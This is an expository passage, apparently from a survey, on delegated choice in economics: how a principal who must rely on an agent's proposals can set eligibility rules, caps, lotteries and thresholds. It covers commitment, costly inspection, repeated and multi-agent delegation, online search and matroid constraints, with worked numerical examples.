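| λ and κ | His chance of learning if she has the last word | Her payoff | His chance of learning if he has it | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 59% | 54 | 71% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39 | 75% | 39 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 30 | 78% | 17 |

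The agent works harder when the principal can't overrule him, so handing over authority is a form of commitment. She gains from it when their interests are close, but when they are distant, his extra effort goes into finding projects that she hardly values. A mere promise not to overrule him wouldn't have the same effect, because she would gain by breaking it. With λ = 0.8, she would gain 20 each time she knew her own favourite and he had picked a different one.

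She can also weaken her power to overrule without giving it up. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss with authority over several subordinates should take on more of them than she can comfortably supervise. In the example, if λ and κ are both 0.8 and learning becomes twice as hard for her, her payoff rises from 54 to 59 because he expects less interference. They remark that a promise to play golf instead of checking projects wouldn't work, since she would go back to checking as soon as that suited her. Being overloaded is credible because she really has no time. Urgent decisions have a similar effect because she approves more proposals without checking them.

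Another device is to let the agent start a project without approval but allow the principal to stop it later at a cost. She then steps in only when the damage exceeds that cost. The agent has more reason to work than if he needed approval beforehand, and she is safer than if she could never intervene.

### Keeping a promise without a contract

Handing over authority binds the principal only if she can't take it back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always take it back inside a firm, because she can overturn any subordinate's decision. She can then delegate only informally, by promising not to overrule the subordinate. She will keep the promise only if she would lose more in later dealings than she would gain by breaking it.

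The star-only rule shows how much future vacancies must matter to the firm for it to keep its word. Suppose the firm has a series of vacancies and uses a new recruiter for each, and every recruiter knows whom it hired before. Let δ be the value to the firm today of a payoff of 1 at the next vacancy, allowing for the delay and the chance that there won't be another vacancy. If the firm breaks its rule and hires the steady candidate, it gains 1 now, but from then on recruiters propose only steady candidates, and its average payoff per vacancy falls from 2 to 1. In today's terms, it loses δ + δ² + δ³ + ... = δ/(1 − δ). The firm keeps its word if this loss is at least 1, so δ must be at least one half. A firm that doesn't mind waiting meets this condition if, after each vacancy, the chance of another is at least one half.

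If the star is available with probability q, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(10q). At q = 0.5, a δ of 0.2 is enough, while at q = 0.11 the firm needs a δ of 0.91. Repeated dealings therefore support a rule most easily when q is high, which is also when the rule is worth most.

Repeated dealings help much less when only the firm can see the lottery. The firm will follow the draw honestly only if it doesn't care which way the draw goes, so whatever it gains now by hiring the steady candidate, it must lose later. The lottery then adds nothing to the 2 that the firm gets from the star-only rule. The firm can reach 2.4 only if recruiters can see the draw too. For example, it might use the last digit of a state lottery number drawn after the recruiter makes his proposal. The firm then has more to lose by cheating, and a δ of 0.42 is enough.

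Recruiters also have to find out when the firm breaks a rule. The recruiter who sees it happen has no reason to complain, because he has just placed his favourite candidate. If the firm's breaches become known only one time in four, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Publishing the rule and every decision made under it helps, because later agents can compare the two. A competition authority that publishes its merger test and the reasons for its rulings can therefore commit more credibly than a head office that approves projects in private.

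If the principal breaks a promise to accept bad options, she hurts the agent, who then has good reason to make it known. In the example where each look takes effort worth 0.3, she has to accept a loss of up to 0.52 to protect an average payoff of 0.44 per search. If the agent gives up after a broken promise and no later agent searches for her, she needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.54 to keep her promise.

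The condition is harder to meet for a boss who promises not to overrule. With λ = 0.8, letting the agent decide brings her only 4.6 more per project than keeping the last word, and breaking the promise can gain her 20, so δ has to be at least 0.81. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient boss with enough subordinates should instead aim for a reputation for overruling them only when a project would do her real harm.

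Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational Delegation*, find the best such arrangement for any degree of patience on the principal's part. They use Holmström's setting, where the decision is a number such as a budget. One long-lived principal meets a series of agents, each for a single period. Depending on how much she values the future and how far the agents' wishes differ from hers, she may do best to let them make any decision below a limit, or to leave them no discretion at all. If the agents' wishes are close to hers, the limit is best for almost any distribution of states. Outsourcing the decision can be best only if she is so impatient that she could hardly keep a promise.

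## What if she cannot check the proposal or does not know the odds?

A firm that promises to hire only stars has to recognise a star when the recruiter proposes one. To choose that rule, it also has to know roughly how often stars turn up. The guarantee of half the first-best assumes both. But a government may not learn for years what a policy was worth, and a firm hiring its first data scientist has little idea how many good ones there are.

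### Paying to check

In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, the agent sees the value of every option and can lie about it. The principal can learn an option's x by checking it at a cost c, or she can take an option without checking it. She knows the distribution of each x but nothing about the agent's tastes, so the paper judges a procedure by her payoff when the agent's tastes are the worst possible for her.

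An agent who might lie is still very useful if checks are cheap. Suppose a recruiter knows a hundred people, each worth 1 to the firm with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing, and a check costs 0.02. On its own, the firm would do best to hire someone unchecked, for an expected gain of 0.01, because a check costs twice that. With the recruiter, the firm can promise to check whomever he proposes and hire only if the check goes well. He then gains nothing by proposing anyone unsuitable, so the firm pays for a check only when there is somebody worth hiring. The probability of that is 0.63, so the firm's expected gain is 0.63 × 0.98 = 0.62.

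When checks are expensive, though, no procedure can guarantee the firm a fixed share of the first-best. Suppose the recruiter knows ten people, each worth 10 with probability 1/10, and a check costs 10. The first-best, in which the firm sees everyone's value, is 6.5 on average. A check costs as much as the best candidate is worth, so the firm never gains by checking and has to rely on the recruiter's word. But if some message gets Anna hired unchecked, a recruiter who wants to place Anna will send it whether she is worth 10 or nothing. The firm therefore gets 1 on average, the same as if it had picked a name at random, which is 15 per cent of the first-best. With a hundred people, each worth 100 with probability 1/100, and a check that costs 100, its share is below 2 per cent.

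The paper's own proof of this uses a lower price, 5.9 in the ten-person example, which is too low. At that price the firm could again check only the person the recruiter proposes, and it would net 2.7, or 41 per cent of the first-best. The conclusion still holds because prices can be higher.

The first-best is out of reach, so the paper compares procedures with a weaker benchmark, the most that any procedure without lotteries could earn against the least convenient agent. If consulting the agent is free, the principal can always get at least a third of this benchmark by using the better of two simple plans. One is to take the option with the highest average value without checking it or consulting the agent. The other is to ask the agent for one proposal, check it, and accept it if x − c reaches a threshold.

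The better of the two plans earns at least a third of the benchmark. Let A be the highest average value of any option, and let B be the expected maximum of (x − c)⁺ over all the options. The first plan earns A. The second earns at least B/2, because the one-half guarantee applies to x − c just as it did to x. The benchmark is at most A + B, because its earnings come from two kinds of cases. If the principal takes an option after checking it, or after checking another that costs at least as much to check, she nets at most x − c, and such cases contribute at most B. Otherwise she takes the option unchecked. Against an agent who always prefers options that are cheaper to check, whether she takes an option in this way does not depend on its value, so these cases contribute at most A. If neither plan earns more than M, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so the benchmark is at most 3M.

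The paper's method can earn as little as a third of the most the firm could earn. For example, two candidates are free to check and are each worth 10 with probability 0.1, while a third is certainly worth 1 but costs 1 to check. The firm does best to check the first two and, if neither is worth 10, hire the third unchecked, which earns 2.71 on average. The paper's method compares A, which is 1, with the guaranteed B/2, which is 0.95, so it hires the third candidate and earns 1. As the prizes become rarer and larger, its share of the best possible earnings falls toward one third. A firm that worked out what the plan guaranteeing B/2 would really earn would choose that plan and get 1.9 on average.

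If all checks cost the same, the guarantee rises to a half. If some message gets an option accepted without any check, an agent who loves that option always sends that message, and the principal gets at most A. Otherwise, she always makes at least one check and gets at most B.

Consulting the agent may also cost something, such as a retainer. If the retainer is a fraction α of B, and α is below one half, the principal can secure (1 − 2α)/(3 − 4α) of the benchmark. That is a quarter when α = 0.25 and a seventh when α = 0.4. If the retainer is so large that B minus the retainer is less than she could earn alone, she can search without the agent and secure almost half of the benchmark. She may fall slightly short of half because her own best search is hard to compute when she may take options unchecked. It is not known whether she can count on any fixed share when the retainer lies between these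 two ranges.

### Ruling options in or out by name

Sometimes the principal can't check values at all, but she knows which options there are and can forbid some of them. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) gives the example of a firm that buys a machine for a specialist to use. Only the specialist can judge the quality of each brand, but the firm pays, so he leans towards expensive brands. A health service has a similar problem with doctors who earn more from costlier treatments.

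In their model, each option is worth x to the principal and y = x + b to the agent, where the bias b is a fixed number that both know. Only the agent sees x. In the machine example, x is quality minus price, and b is the price. The principal draws up a list of permitted options, and the agent takes the one he likes best.

The first-best is again out of reach. Suppose there are ten machines, each worth just under 1 to the firm with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. The specialist's bias is 1 for the first machine, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. Differences in bias always outweigh differences in quality, so he takes the highest-numbered machine on the list whatever it is worth, and the firm gets 0.1 on average. The first-best is 0.65, and the share of it that the firm gets shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of machines n grows. If the firm could check a machine's value,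 it would refuse worthless machines, and the specialist would have to propose a good one if there was one.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare simple lists with the best list. Finding the best list is difficult. Thirty machines allow about a billion lists, and the effect of adding one machine depends on which others are there, since it may tempt the agent away from something better. The problem is NP-hard. The proof translates a known hard puzzle, splitting a set of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals, into the problem of choosing a list. Each number becomes an option with small chances of doing the principal good or harm. The harm grows in proportion to the total of the numbers on the list, while the good grows more and more slowly, and the probabilities are set so that the numbers on the best list add up to exactly half of the full total.

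A cap on the bias is much simpler than a list. In the machine example, the cap is a budget, and in the health service it is a limit on the cost of treatment. There are only as many different caps as options, so the principal can try them all. If the values of the options are independent, the best cap gives her at least a third of what the best list would.

The proof splits the best list's earnings in two. Let u be the largest bias on that list. Since x is never negative, the agent always gets at least u. When he picks an option with bias b, its value to the principal is

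x = (x + b − u) + (u − b).

If S and D are the averages of the two parts, the best list earns S + D. When the principal sets a cap at u, the agent can still choose anything on the best list. If he chooses something else, he likes it at least as much as his pick from that list, and its bias is at most u, so it is worth at least x + b − u to her. This cap therefore earns at least S.

A lower cap, at u − D/2, earns at least D/2. It also allows options that the best list left out, and the agent may prefer one of these. Because values are independent, we can fix the values of these extra options at whatever is worst for the principal. If one of them is worth at least u to the agent, he always gets at least u from an option whose bias is at most u − D/2, so that option is worth at least D/2 to her. If none of them is, he never chooses one over a pick from the best list that the cap still allows.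 The picks that the cap forbids account for less than half of D, so at least half remains. The best list thus earns at most what the first cap earns plus twice what the second earns, and the better of the two caps earns at least a third of what the best list does.

The factor of one third cannot be improved. In the example showing this, the options with the lowest and highest biases are each worth 1 to the principal one time in a hundred, and an option in between is always worth 0.01. A list allowing only these three options earns about 0.03. The example also has decoys, which the agent slightly prefers, with biases close to those of the middle and highest options. No cap can exclude the decoys without also excluding a useful option, so every cap earns about 0.01 or less.

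Caps can do much worse if the agent has an alternative, such as buying elsewhere, that the principal can't forbid and whose value to him varies. The best cap may then earn only about 1/n of what the best list earns. This can happen only when the best list's earnings come from values that are enormous and extremely rare.

*Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that comes as close to the best list as the principal wants. Rounding the numbers is the usual way to speed up such a calculation, but it is risky here because the agent may be almost indifferent between two options that are worth very different amounts to the principal. A small error in y can then lead to a wrong prediction of which option the agent will choose.

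They show that these near-ties hardly matter. Under the best list, the worst 10 per cent of cases for the agent supply at most 20 per cent of the principal's payoff, and in general the worst fraction q supplies at most a fraction 2q. Near-ties are rare in the cases that turn out well for him. If each of two independent options has a chance of 1/n of reaching the top 1/n of his outcomes, the chance that both do is only 1/n². So the method sorts his outcomes into M equally likely bands and estimates the principal's payoff in each band, ignoring ties. The estimates are poor in the low bands, but those bands contribute little to her payoff.

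The list it finds falls short of the best one by a fraction of order (log M)/M. For any chosen M, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but it grows with M. The method also works when the biases are random or the agent has an outside alternative, which is when caps could fail badly, but the shortfall then shrinks only like 1/√M. A health service might still prefer a cap, because a doctor can see the reason for a cost limit more easily than for a list that permits an expensive treatment and forbids a cheaper one.

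### Setting a rule without knowing the odds

Hajiaghayi and Shin noted that with a single agent and an unknown distribution, she cannot be guaranteed any fixed share of the first-best. Suppose again that she can check proposals for free, and that she announces an eligible set. If she accepts everything, the agent may have one option worth 1 to her that he loves and another worth a million that he cares little about. He proposes the first, and she gets a millionth of the first-best. If the set leaves out any option that is good for her, that may be the only kind the agent ever has, and she gets nothing. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) make this second argument in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, and find that competition between agents can make up for some of the missing knowledge.

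Accepting proposals at random doesn't help. If his only option is worth 1 to each of them, she must accept it with probability at least s to secure a share s of its value. He then gains more by proposing that option even when he also has one worth a million to her and less than s to him. Knowing the distribution of options solves the problem because it tells her whether she is more likely to lose by rejecting the first option when he has nothing better for her or by accepting it when he does.

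She can still limit her loss in absolute terms. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) define her regret as the value of the best option the agent has minus what she gets on average, and look for the rule that minimizes her largest possible regret. They assume that x is between 0 and 1 and y is between some minimum m and 1.

Without lotteries, she can't guarantee a loss below 0.5. Consider an option worth 0.5 to her and 1 to the agent. If her rule accepts it, he may be hiding an option worth 1 to her, in which case she loses 0.5. If her rule refuses it, it may be all he has, and she also loses 0.5. Accepting exactly the options worth at least 0.5 to her keeps her loss to at most 0.5 in every case.

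With a lottery she can do better, provided that every option is worth something to the agent. Their rule accepts a proposal for certain if

x ≥ 1/(2 − m),

and otherwise accepts it with probability m/y. The chance falls as y rises, so that every option below the bar gives the agent the same expected payoff, m. An option above the bar gives him at least m for certain, so he never gains by hiding it behind one below the bar. If he has several options above the bar, he still proposes the one he likes best, but she then loses at most 1 minus the bar. If everything he has is below the bar, he is indifferent, and he may as well propose whatever gives her the most on average. An agent who likes a poor project very much faces a lower chance of approval than one who is lukewarm about it, because the first has more reason to hide something better.

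Suppose an option is worth x to her and 1 to him. If she accepts it with probability above m, he will propose it even when he also has an option worth 1 to her and m to him, and she then loses at least 1 − x. If she accepts it with probability m or less, she loses at least (1 − m)x when it is his only option. She sets the bar at x = 1/(2 − m), where these two minimum losses are equal.

| Least that any option is worth to the agent (m) | Bar for certain acceptance | Chance of accepting an option below the bar that he values at 1 | Largest possible loss |
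|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.17 |

As m rises, the agent's preferences weaken, and a smaller incentive is enough to make him give up a favourite. So the principal can raise the threshold and be more generous below it.

This rule doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because it limits the loss and not the share. If m is 0 and no option is ever worth more than 0.3, the principal refuses everything and gets nothing, but her regret never exceeds 0.3. She still has to know the highest possible x and the lowest possible y. In the earlier case of ten uniform draws, where those limits are right and m is 0, she earns 0.75 with a bar of 0.5 if the agent's tastes are unrelated to hers and 0.59 if they are opposed. If she knew the distribution, she could earn 0.83 and 0.78 by setting the best bar for each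 case.

A lottery works only if the principal has a reputation for keeping to the odds, and she can have one even in a situation too new for her to know the distribution. Guo and Shmaya illustrate this with an example from Ross, who surveyed twelve large manufacturers in the early 1980s. An employee has thought of several ways to save energy at a heater but can propose only one. The division can approve a small project, but one that costs over a million dollars has to go to a corporate committee and needs enthusiastic support from several managers, which projects that only cut costs seldom get. He has seen what happened to colleagues' proposals, so he proposes the small one. The extra layers of approval act as the lottery by lowering the odds for the bigger projects that employees tend to prefer. He learned those odds from colleagues' proposals in quite different areas, which gave the company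 little information about heaters.

### Learning from one round to the next

A firm that hires freelancers through the same online platform every month can learn what workers the platform offers. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) uses this example. The platform wants workers who finish quickly, so that it can assign them to someone else, and the firm wants good ones. The firm knows nothing about the distribution of workers at first. In each of T rounds, it announces an eligible set, the platform proposes one worker, and the firm sees that worker's value. All values lie between 0 and 1. The firm's loss is the total value it gives up compared with using the best fixed eligible set in every round, assuming the platform would always propose its favourite worker from that set.

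Learning is easy if the agent thinks only about the current round and has the same options every time. Suppose he has three workers worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 to the firm, and he likes the first best and the last least. The firm first accepts anyone and gets 0.3. It then asks for more than 0.3 and gets 0.6, and asks for more than 0.6 and gets 0.8. When it asks for more than 0.8 it gets nobody, so from then on it asks for at least 0.8. Its total loss is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.5, no matter how many rounds follow. With K options, the total loss is at most of order K. If the agent has many options, the firm can adapt a method for a seller to find the highest price a buyer will pay. Its total loss over T rounds then grows like log log T, which rises by only about a third when T goes from a thousand to a million.

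If the values change randomly from round to round, the firm learns little from a single refusal. It can try several thresholds repeatedly and gradually concentrate on the one with the highest average payoff. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the loss over T rounds grows like √(T log T), as long as one threshold is clearly best and payoffs fall smoothly on either side of it. The number of thresholds to try is about (T/log T)^(1/4), which is only six for 10,000 rounds. With few thresholds the firm learns quickly which is best, but the best of them may be some way from the ideal one.

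A far-sighted agent has a reason to keep the principal from learning the odds. Suppose he has one option worth 0.5 to each side and another worth 0.75 to each side. Proposing the second would give both sides more in this round, but the principal may then expect as much in future and refuse him when he has nothing so good. An agent who cares about all rounds equally can make the principal's loss grow in proportion to T, whatever she does.

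To see why, suppose he has either one option, worth 0.5 to her and 1 to him, or that option and a second, worth 1 to her and 0.1 to him. She doesn't know which. If he has only the first option, she must accept it in nearly every round, and so in at least two thirds of them, or her loss will grow in proportion to T. If he has both, she must likewise get the second option in at least two thirds of the rounds, so he would earn at most 0.1 × 2T/3 + T/3 = 0.4T. By pretending to have only the first, he earns at least 2T/3. So he pretends, and she keeps getting 0.5 when she could have had 1.

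She can learn from a far-sighted agent who is less patient. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth only γ times as much to him as the same payoff now. She then announces that she will act on what she sees only after a delay of

D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε) rounds, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ).

After a long enough delay, the consequences matter so little to him that he won't give up even ε today to avoid them. If γ is 0.9 and every option is worth at least 0.1 to him, a delay of about 46 rounds is enough to make him propose something whenever he has an eligible option. If γ is 0.99, she needs a delay of about 690 rounds. So the method could suit a platform that makes thousands of decisions a week, but would hardly suit a firm that fills ten posts a year.

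| The agent | His options | How the principal's total loss grows over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | The same every round | The smaller of K and log log T |
| Short-sighted | New values every round | √(T log T) |
| Far-sighted but impatient | The same every round | T_γ log(T_γ/y_min) + log T |
| Far-sighted but impatient | New values every round | √(T log T), plus a term that depends on his patience |
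| Far-sighted and patient | The same every round | In proportion to T |

Here y_min is the least that any option is worth to the agent, and the principal has to know it. If it can be almost zero, of order e^(−T), the loss grows in proportion to T even against an impatient agent, because he would lose almost nothing by hiding that option permanently. When values change every round, the result for far-sighted agents also requires options that differ a lot in x to differ a lot in y. Otherwise an agent who was nearly indifferent between two options could mislead her and lose almost nothing by it.

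The results for short-sighted agents also apply to a principal who deals with a new agent in every round, since an agent who will not return has no reason to hide anything. A firm that changes recruiters often could learn the market faster than one that keeps the same recruiter for years, if all the recruiters draw on the same pool of candidates.

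## Do several agents or larger proposals help?

A firm that doesn't know the odds can't set a sensible rule for a single recruiter, but it can hire two, ask each for one name, and take the better candidate. Hajiaghayi and colleagues study this arrangement with any number of agents, where only the agent whose proposal wins gains anything. Their example is a grant agency that funds one project from several research groups' proposals.

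### Rival agents

Suppose one recruiter knows people worth 4, 7 and 9 to the firm, and the other knows people worth 5 and 6. The firm accepts anyone, and each recruiter knows whom the other has found. The first recruiter may like the person worth 4 best, but if he proposed that person, the second recruiter would win by proposing the person worth 6. So the first has to propose the person worth 7 or the one worth 9.

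If the agents are ranked by the best option each has found, the firm always gets at least the value of the second-ranked agent's best option. If the winning proposal were worth less, at least one of the top two agents would be losing when he could win by proposing his best option. The firm doesn't need to know the odds, because the rival's best option sets the minimum, which tends to be high when the market is good. The firm must break ties by a fixed order. If it tossed a coin, both recruiters might propose poor candidates they liked and accept an even chance of winning.

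The outcome can be much worse for the firm if the recruiters don't know what the others have found. Suppose a recruiter values one candidate at 100 and another, whom the firm would prefer, at 1. If he knows that a rival can beat the first candidate, he proposes the second. But if he thinks the first has a 5 per cent chance of winning, he expects to gain 5 by proposing that person and at most 1 by proposing the second, so he proposes the first. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that when interests are opposed in this way, every agent may propose the option that is worst for the principal.

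The table uses the earlier example of ten uniform draws between 0 and 1, where the first-best is 0.91, and divides the draws among different numbers of agents. It assumes that the agents' tastes are as bad for the firm as possible.

| Who holds the ten options | Accept anything; agents know each other's finds | Accept anything; agents don't know | Best bar, set with known odds; agents don't know |
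|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Two agents with five each | At least 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Five agents with two each | At least 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

A firm that knows nothing about the market thus does almost as well with two well-informed rival agents as it would with one agent if it knew the odds and set the best bar. Recruiters for the same small trade may know each other's candidates well enough for this, but research groups that apply for a grant usually don't know what the others will propose.

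A firm that knows the odds gains from extra agents even if they know nothing about each other. Bechtel and Dughmi (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, prove that with k similar agents the principal can secure a share p of the first-best, where

p^k + p = 1.

This gives 50 per cent for one agent, 62 for two, 75 for five, 84 for ten and 97 for a hundred. Similar agents are agents whose options follow the same distributions, though the distributions may differ between one agent's options.

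The proof extends the one for a single agent. The firm sets a bar θ that any one agent fails to reach with probability p. At least one agent reaches it with probability 1 − p^k, and the firm then gets at least θ. The firm also gets the full value of the best option, x*, whenever the agent who has it holds no other eligible option, because he must propose it and nothing can beat it. The probability of that is at least p, so

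her payoff ≥ (1 − p^k)θ + p E[(x* − θ)⁺].

If 1 − p^k equals p, the right-hand side is at least p times E[x*]. With one agent, a high bar often leaves the post empty, but with ten the firm can set a bar so high that each agent usually has at most one option that reaches it, and still expect at least one agent to have such an option.

This argument doesn't use competition between agents, so it holds even if every agent wants to hurt the firm and cares only about keeping some chance of winning. Bechtel and Dughmi also show that ordinary self-interested rivals can have preferences that make them behave exactly this way. So in the worst case, the firm gains from more agents only because they bring more options. The share can't approach 1 faster than 1 − 1/k does, up to a constant factor, and the proven guarantee approaches it a little more slowly, like 1 − (ln k)/k. Which of the two rates is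 right remains open.

The firm does better when the agents' tastes are more favorable to it. If their tastes are unrelated to the firm's and both are uniform between 0 and 1, Hajiaghayi and colleagues find that the firm gets its first-best when each agent proposes whatever is best for the firm. But this is only an approximate equilibrium. They show that no agent could gain more than about 0.39 by doing something else, and an agent who could gain that much probably would.

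Extra agents help little if one of them is far better than the rest. Suppose the firm has the recruiter who knows the steady candidate and the star, and adds a second recruiter whose candidates are all worth less than 1. The first recruiter can ignore his rival and propose the steady candidate, as before. Adding more weak rivals never raises the guarantee above one half, and a firm that doesn't know the odds has no guarantee.

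Even similar agents may fail to compete. Suppose each of ten recruiters has a one-in-ten chance of knowing a star, someone worth 100, and everyone else they know is worth about 1. At least one recruiter knows a star 65 per cent of the time, but exactly one does 39 per cent of the time. That recruiter only has to beat nine ordinary candidates, so if he also knows someone slightly better than those, he can propose that person instead of the star. Without a bar, the firm can be sure of only 27 on average, compared with a first-best of 66. A bar of 50 would raise this to 65, but the firm has to know that stars exist to set one.

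Checking proposals also takes time. If five agents have eligible options but the firm can check only three proposals, Hajiaghayi and colleagues can guarantee it the fourth-ranked agent's best option instead of the second-ranked agent's.

### Options that won't wait

So far the agent has been able to look at every option before choosing. But a candidate may accept another job within days, and an investment may be open only briefly. *Delegated online search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent who sees one option per round, must propose it or discard it for good, and can make only one proposal. The principal announces an eligible set for each round.

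Their example has two rounds. In the first, the agent finds an option worth 8 to the principal with probability 1/4, and otherwise one worth 1. The agent values either at 3. In the second round, every option is worth 4 to the principal, but the agent values it at 16 with probability 1/4 and at 2 otherwise. If the principal searched herself, she would take the 8 when it appeared and otherwise wait for the 4, getting 5 on average.

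If she accepts the option he values at 16, he always waits for the second round, because a one-in-four chance of 16 is worth 4 to him. She then gets at most 4. She does better by refusing that option, even though both second-round options are worth 4 to her. He then proposes the first-round option worth 8 to her when he finds it, and she gets 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 0.75 × 4 = 4.25. If she couldn't see how much he valued a proposal, she couldn't tell the two second-round options apart and would get only 4.

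Waiting does far more damage when there are many rounds. Suppose a recruiter sees ten people in turn. Each has a 1/10 chance of suiting the firm, and a suitable person is worth 1 to it. Each person also brings the recruiter a reward, which is independent of whether they suit the firm. The reward is equally likely to be at any of ten levels, each ten thousand times the one below. If the firm did its own search, it would find somebody suitable 65 per cent of the time.

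Suppose the recruiter finds a suitable person at level 4, and the firm would accept one at level 5 in some later round. His chance of finding one in that round is only 1/100, but the reward is ten thousand times larger, so he waits. He therefore proposes someone only if the firm will accept nobody at a higher level later. To get proposals early, the firm has to lower the highest level it accepts as the search goes on, and then it can use only a few levels in each round. Over ten rounds it can use at most 19 of the 100 combinations of round and level. Each turns up with probability 1/100, so the firm gets at most 0.19 instead of 0.65. With a hundred rounds it gets at most 0.02 instead of 0.63.

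Braun and colleagues prove that the share of the first-best the firm can guarantee itself falls like 1/n as the number of rounds n grows, even if the firm accepts proposals by lottery. The firm can always secure at least 1/n by accepting anything in the round with the highest average value and nothing in the others, because the first-best can't exceed the sum of the n averages and the firm gets the largest of them.

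If the agent may make k proposals in turn, or can see k rounds ahead, the guarantee rises to the order of k/n. With five proposals in the ten-round example, the firm can require the recruiter to show it the candidate from each of the first five rounds, and can refuse everyone afterwards if he skips one. It then finds somebody suitable with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With ten proposals it would see everybody and do as well as if it searched itself. An agent who can see five rounds ahead can compare all the options in a block of five. The firm can accept proposals only from the best such block, which leaves it with an ordinary delegated search over five options.

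The bad cases also need an agent whose rewards differ enormously. In the example, the highest is 10³⁶ times the lowest. If the agent instead values options at only β different levels, the firm can choose one level and accept only options at that level that reach a suitable bar. The agent then has no reason to wait, since no eligible option that comes later is worth more to him, so the firm gets what a gambler would get from that level. The best level accounts for at least 1/β of the first-best, and Braun and colleagues show that a guarantee of order 1/β is the best possible.

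If the agent's values can differ by up to a factor of α, the firm can sort them into bands in which the highest value is at most twice the lowest. It accepts options from only one band and keeps the chance of another eligible option appearing later to at most one half. The agent then proposes an eligible option as soon as he finds one, because waiting gives him at most a one-half chance of getting at most twice as much. With α equal to 1,000 there are ten bands, and the loss grows only with the logarithm of α. A better choice of bands secures a share of order (log log α)/(log α), and no rule can do better.

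These results depend on the firm seeing y, the agent's gain from his proposal. If the firm knows the odds but can't see y, its share may fall like 1/√α, and if it knows nothing about his tastes except α, its share may fall like 1/α. An investor who can see the commission an adviser earns on each product can therefore count on much more than one who can't.

### Proposing several options at once

If a firm wants a whole team, the recruiter proposes a set of people. He can again propose the set he likes best, and the firm checks only the people in it. Which sets are possible depends on the number of posts, the budget, or rules such as one hire per department.

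The theory works best when the allowed sets form a matroid. In a matroid, any part of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, someone from the larger set can be added to the smaller one to make another allowed set. "At most two people" and "at most one person per department" are matroids. All the sets that can't be added to therefore have the same size, so a bad choice for one post never leaves another post impossible to fill. A budget usually doesn't give a matroid, because one expensive hire can use up the money for three cheap ones.

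Bechtel and Dughmi studied this problem in 2020, in a version where the agent may also face limits on which options he can look at. They compare the principal with a gambler who accepts several values in turn. If a simple, greedy rule guarantees the gambler a share against the almighty adversary, it guarantees the principal the same share. For matroids, that share is one quarter when the agent can look at everything. Limits on looking multiply it by a further factor, which is 1 − 1/e if those limits also form a matroid, leaving the principal about 16 per cent.

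In November 2026 Abdi and colleagues raised the quarter to one half, which is the best possible because it is already the limit for a single option. Their example has two places and three options. A risky option is worth 12 to the principal with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and the agent values it at 1. Each of two safe options is worth 1 to her and 2 to him. If she could choose, she would take the risky option when it was good, together with a safe one, and otherwise both safe ones. This is worth

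0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.75.

If she accepts any two options, he always proposes the two safe ones, and she gets 2. If she accepts at most one safe option, he fills the other place with the risky one whenever it is good, since he values it at 1 and an empty place at 0. She then gets 1 for certain plus 12 a quarter of the time, or 4 on average. She does worse under this rule only when the risky option is worthless, and then she gets 1 instead of 2.

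In general, the principal sorts the options into blocks, reserves a number of places for each, and sets one threshold per block. She chooses each threshold so that the expected total excess over it equals the threshold times the block's number of places. In the example, the risky block has one place, and its threshold t solves (12 − t)/4 = t, which gives 2.4. The safe block has the other place, and 2 × (1 − t) = t gives 2/3. The proof adds these amounts to get 3.07, and shows that she gets at least that on average and that the first-best is at most twice as much.

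The argument is the same as for a single option, applied to each block, and it covers the worst full set the agent could propose. But the agent must value every option at more than zero, or he might leave a place empty out of indifference.

Without a matroid, the gambler can do much worse than the principal. Suppose a thousand agencies each have three people, each worth 1 to the firm with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise, and the firm can hire from only one agency. Some agency almost certainly has two good people, and with probability 0.63 some agency has three, so the expected first-best is about 2.63. A gambler who sees the people one at a time commits to an agency with his first hire. His best strategy is to hire a good person who is the first he sees from an agency and hope the other two are good, which gives him an expected value of 1.2. A principal whose agent sees everybody can refuse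 any team worth less than 2, and she almost always gets at least 2. With larger teams and more agencies, the gambler's share of the first-best can be arbitrarily small.

Hajiaghayi and Shin report the general result, proved by Banihashem and co-authors in 2025, that the principal's problem and the gambler's match exactly if and only if the possible sets form a matroid. Under other constraints, the principal can still secure a fixed share when the gambler can't, provided that every subset of a possible set is also possible. Bechtel and Dughmi's method still works for some of these constraints, such as budgets, because it only requires the principal to do at least as well as the gambler.

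Banihashem and co-authors could guarantee a share of 0.11 in this wider class. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) raised it to 29/70, about 0.41, in *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*. Their rule depends only on the possible sets and the distributions of x, but it may take very long to compute. A much simpler rule, which sets a single minimum for the proposal's total value, guarantees 0.3.

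They also prove that one half is out of reach here. In their example the firm has a budget of 3.

| Option | Price | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 |
| B | 2 | 9 with probability 1/3, otherwise 0 |
| E | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 10 |
| J | 3 | 900 with probability 1/100, otherwise 0 |

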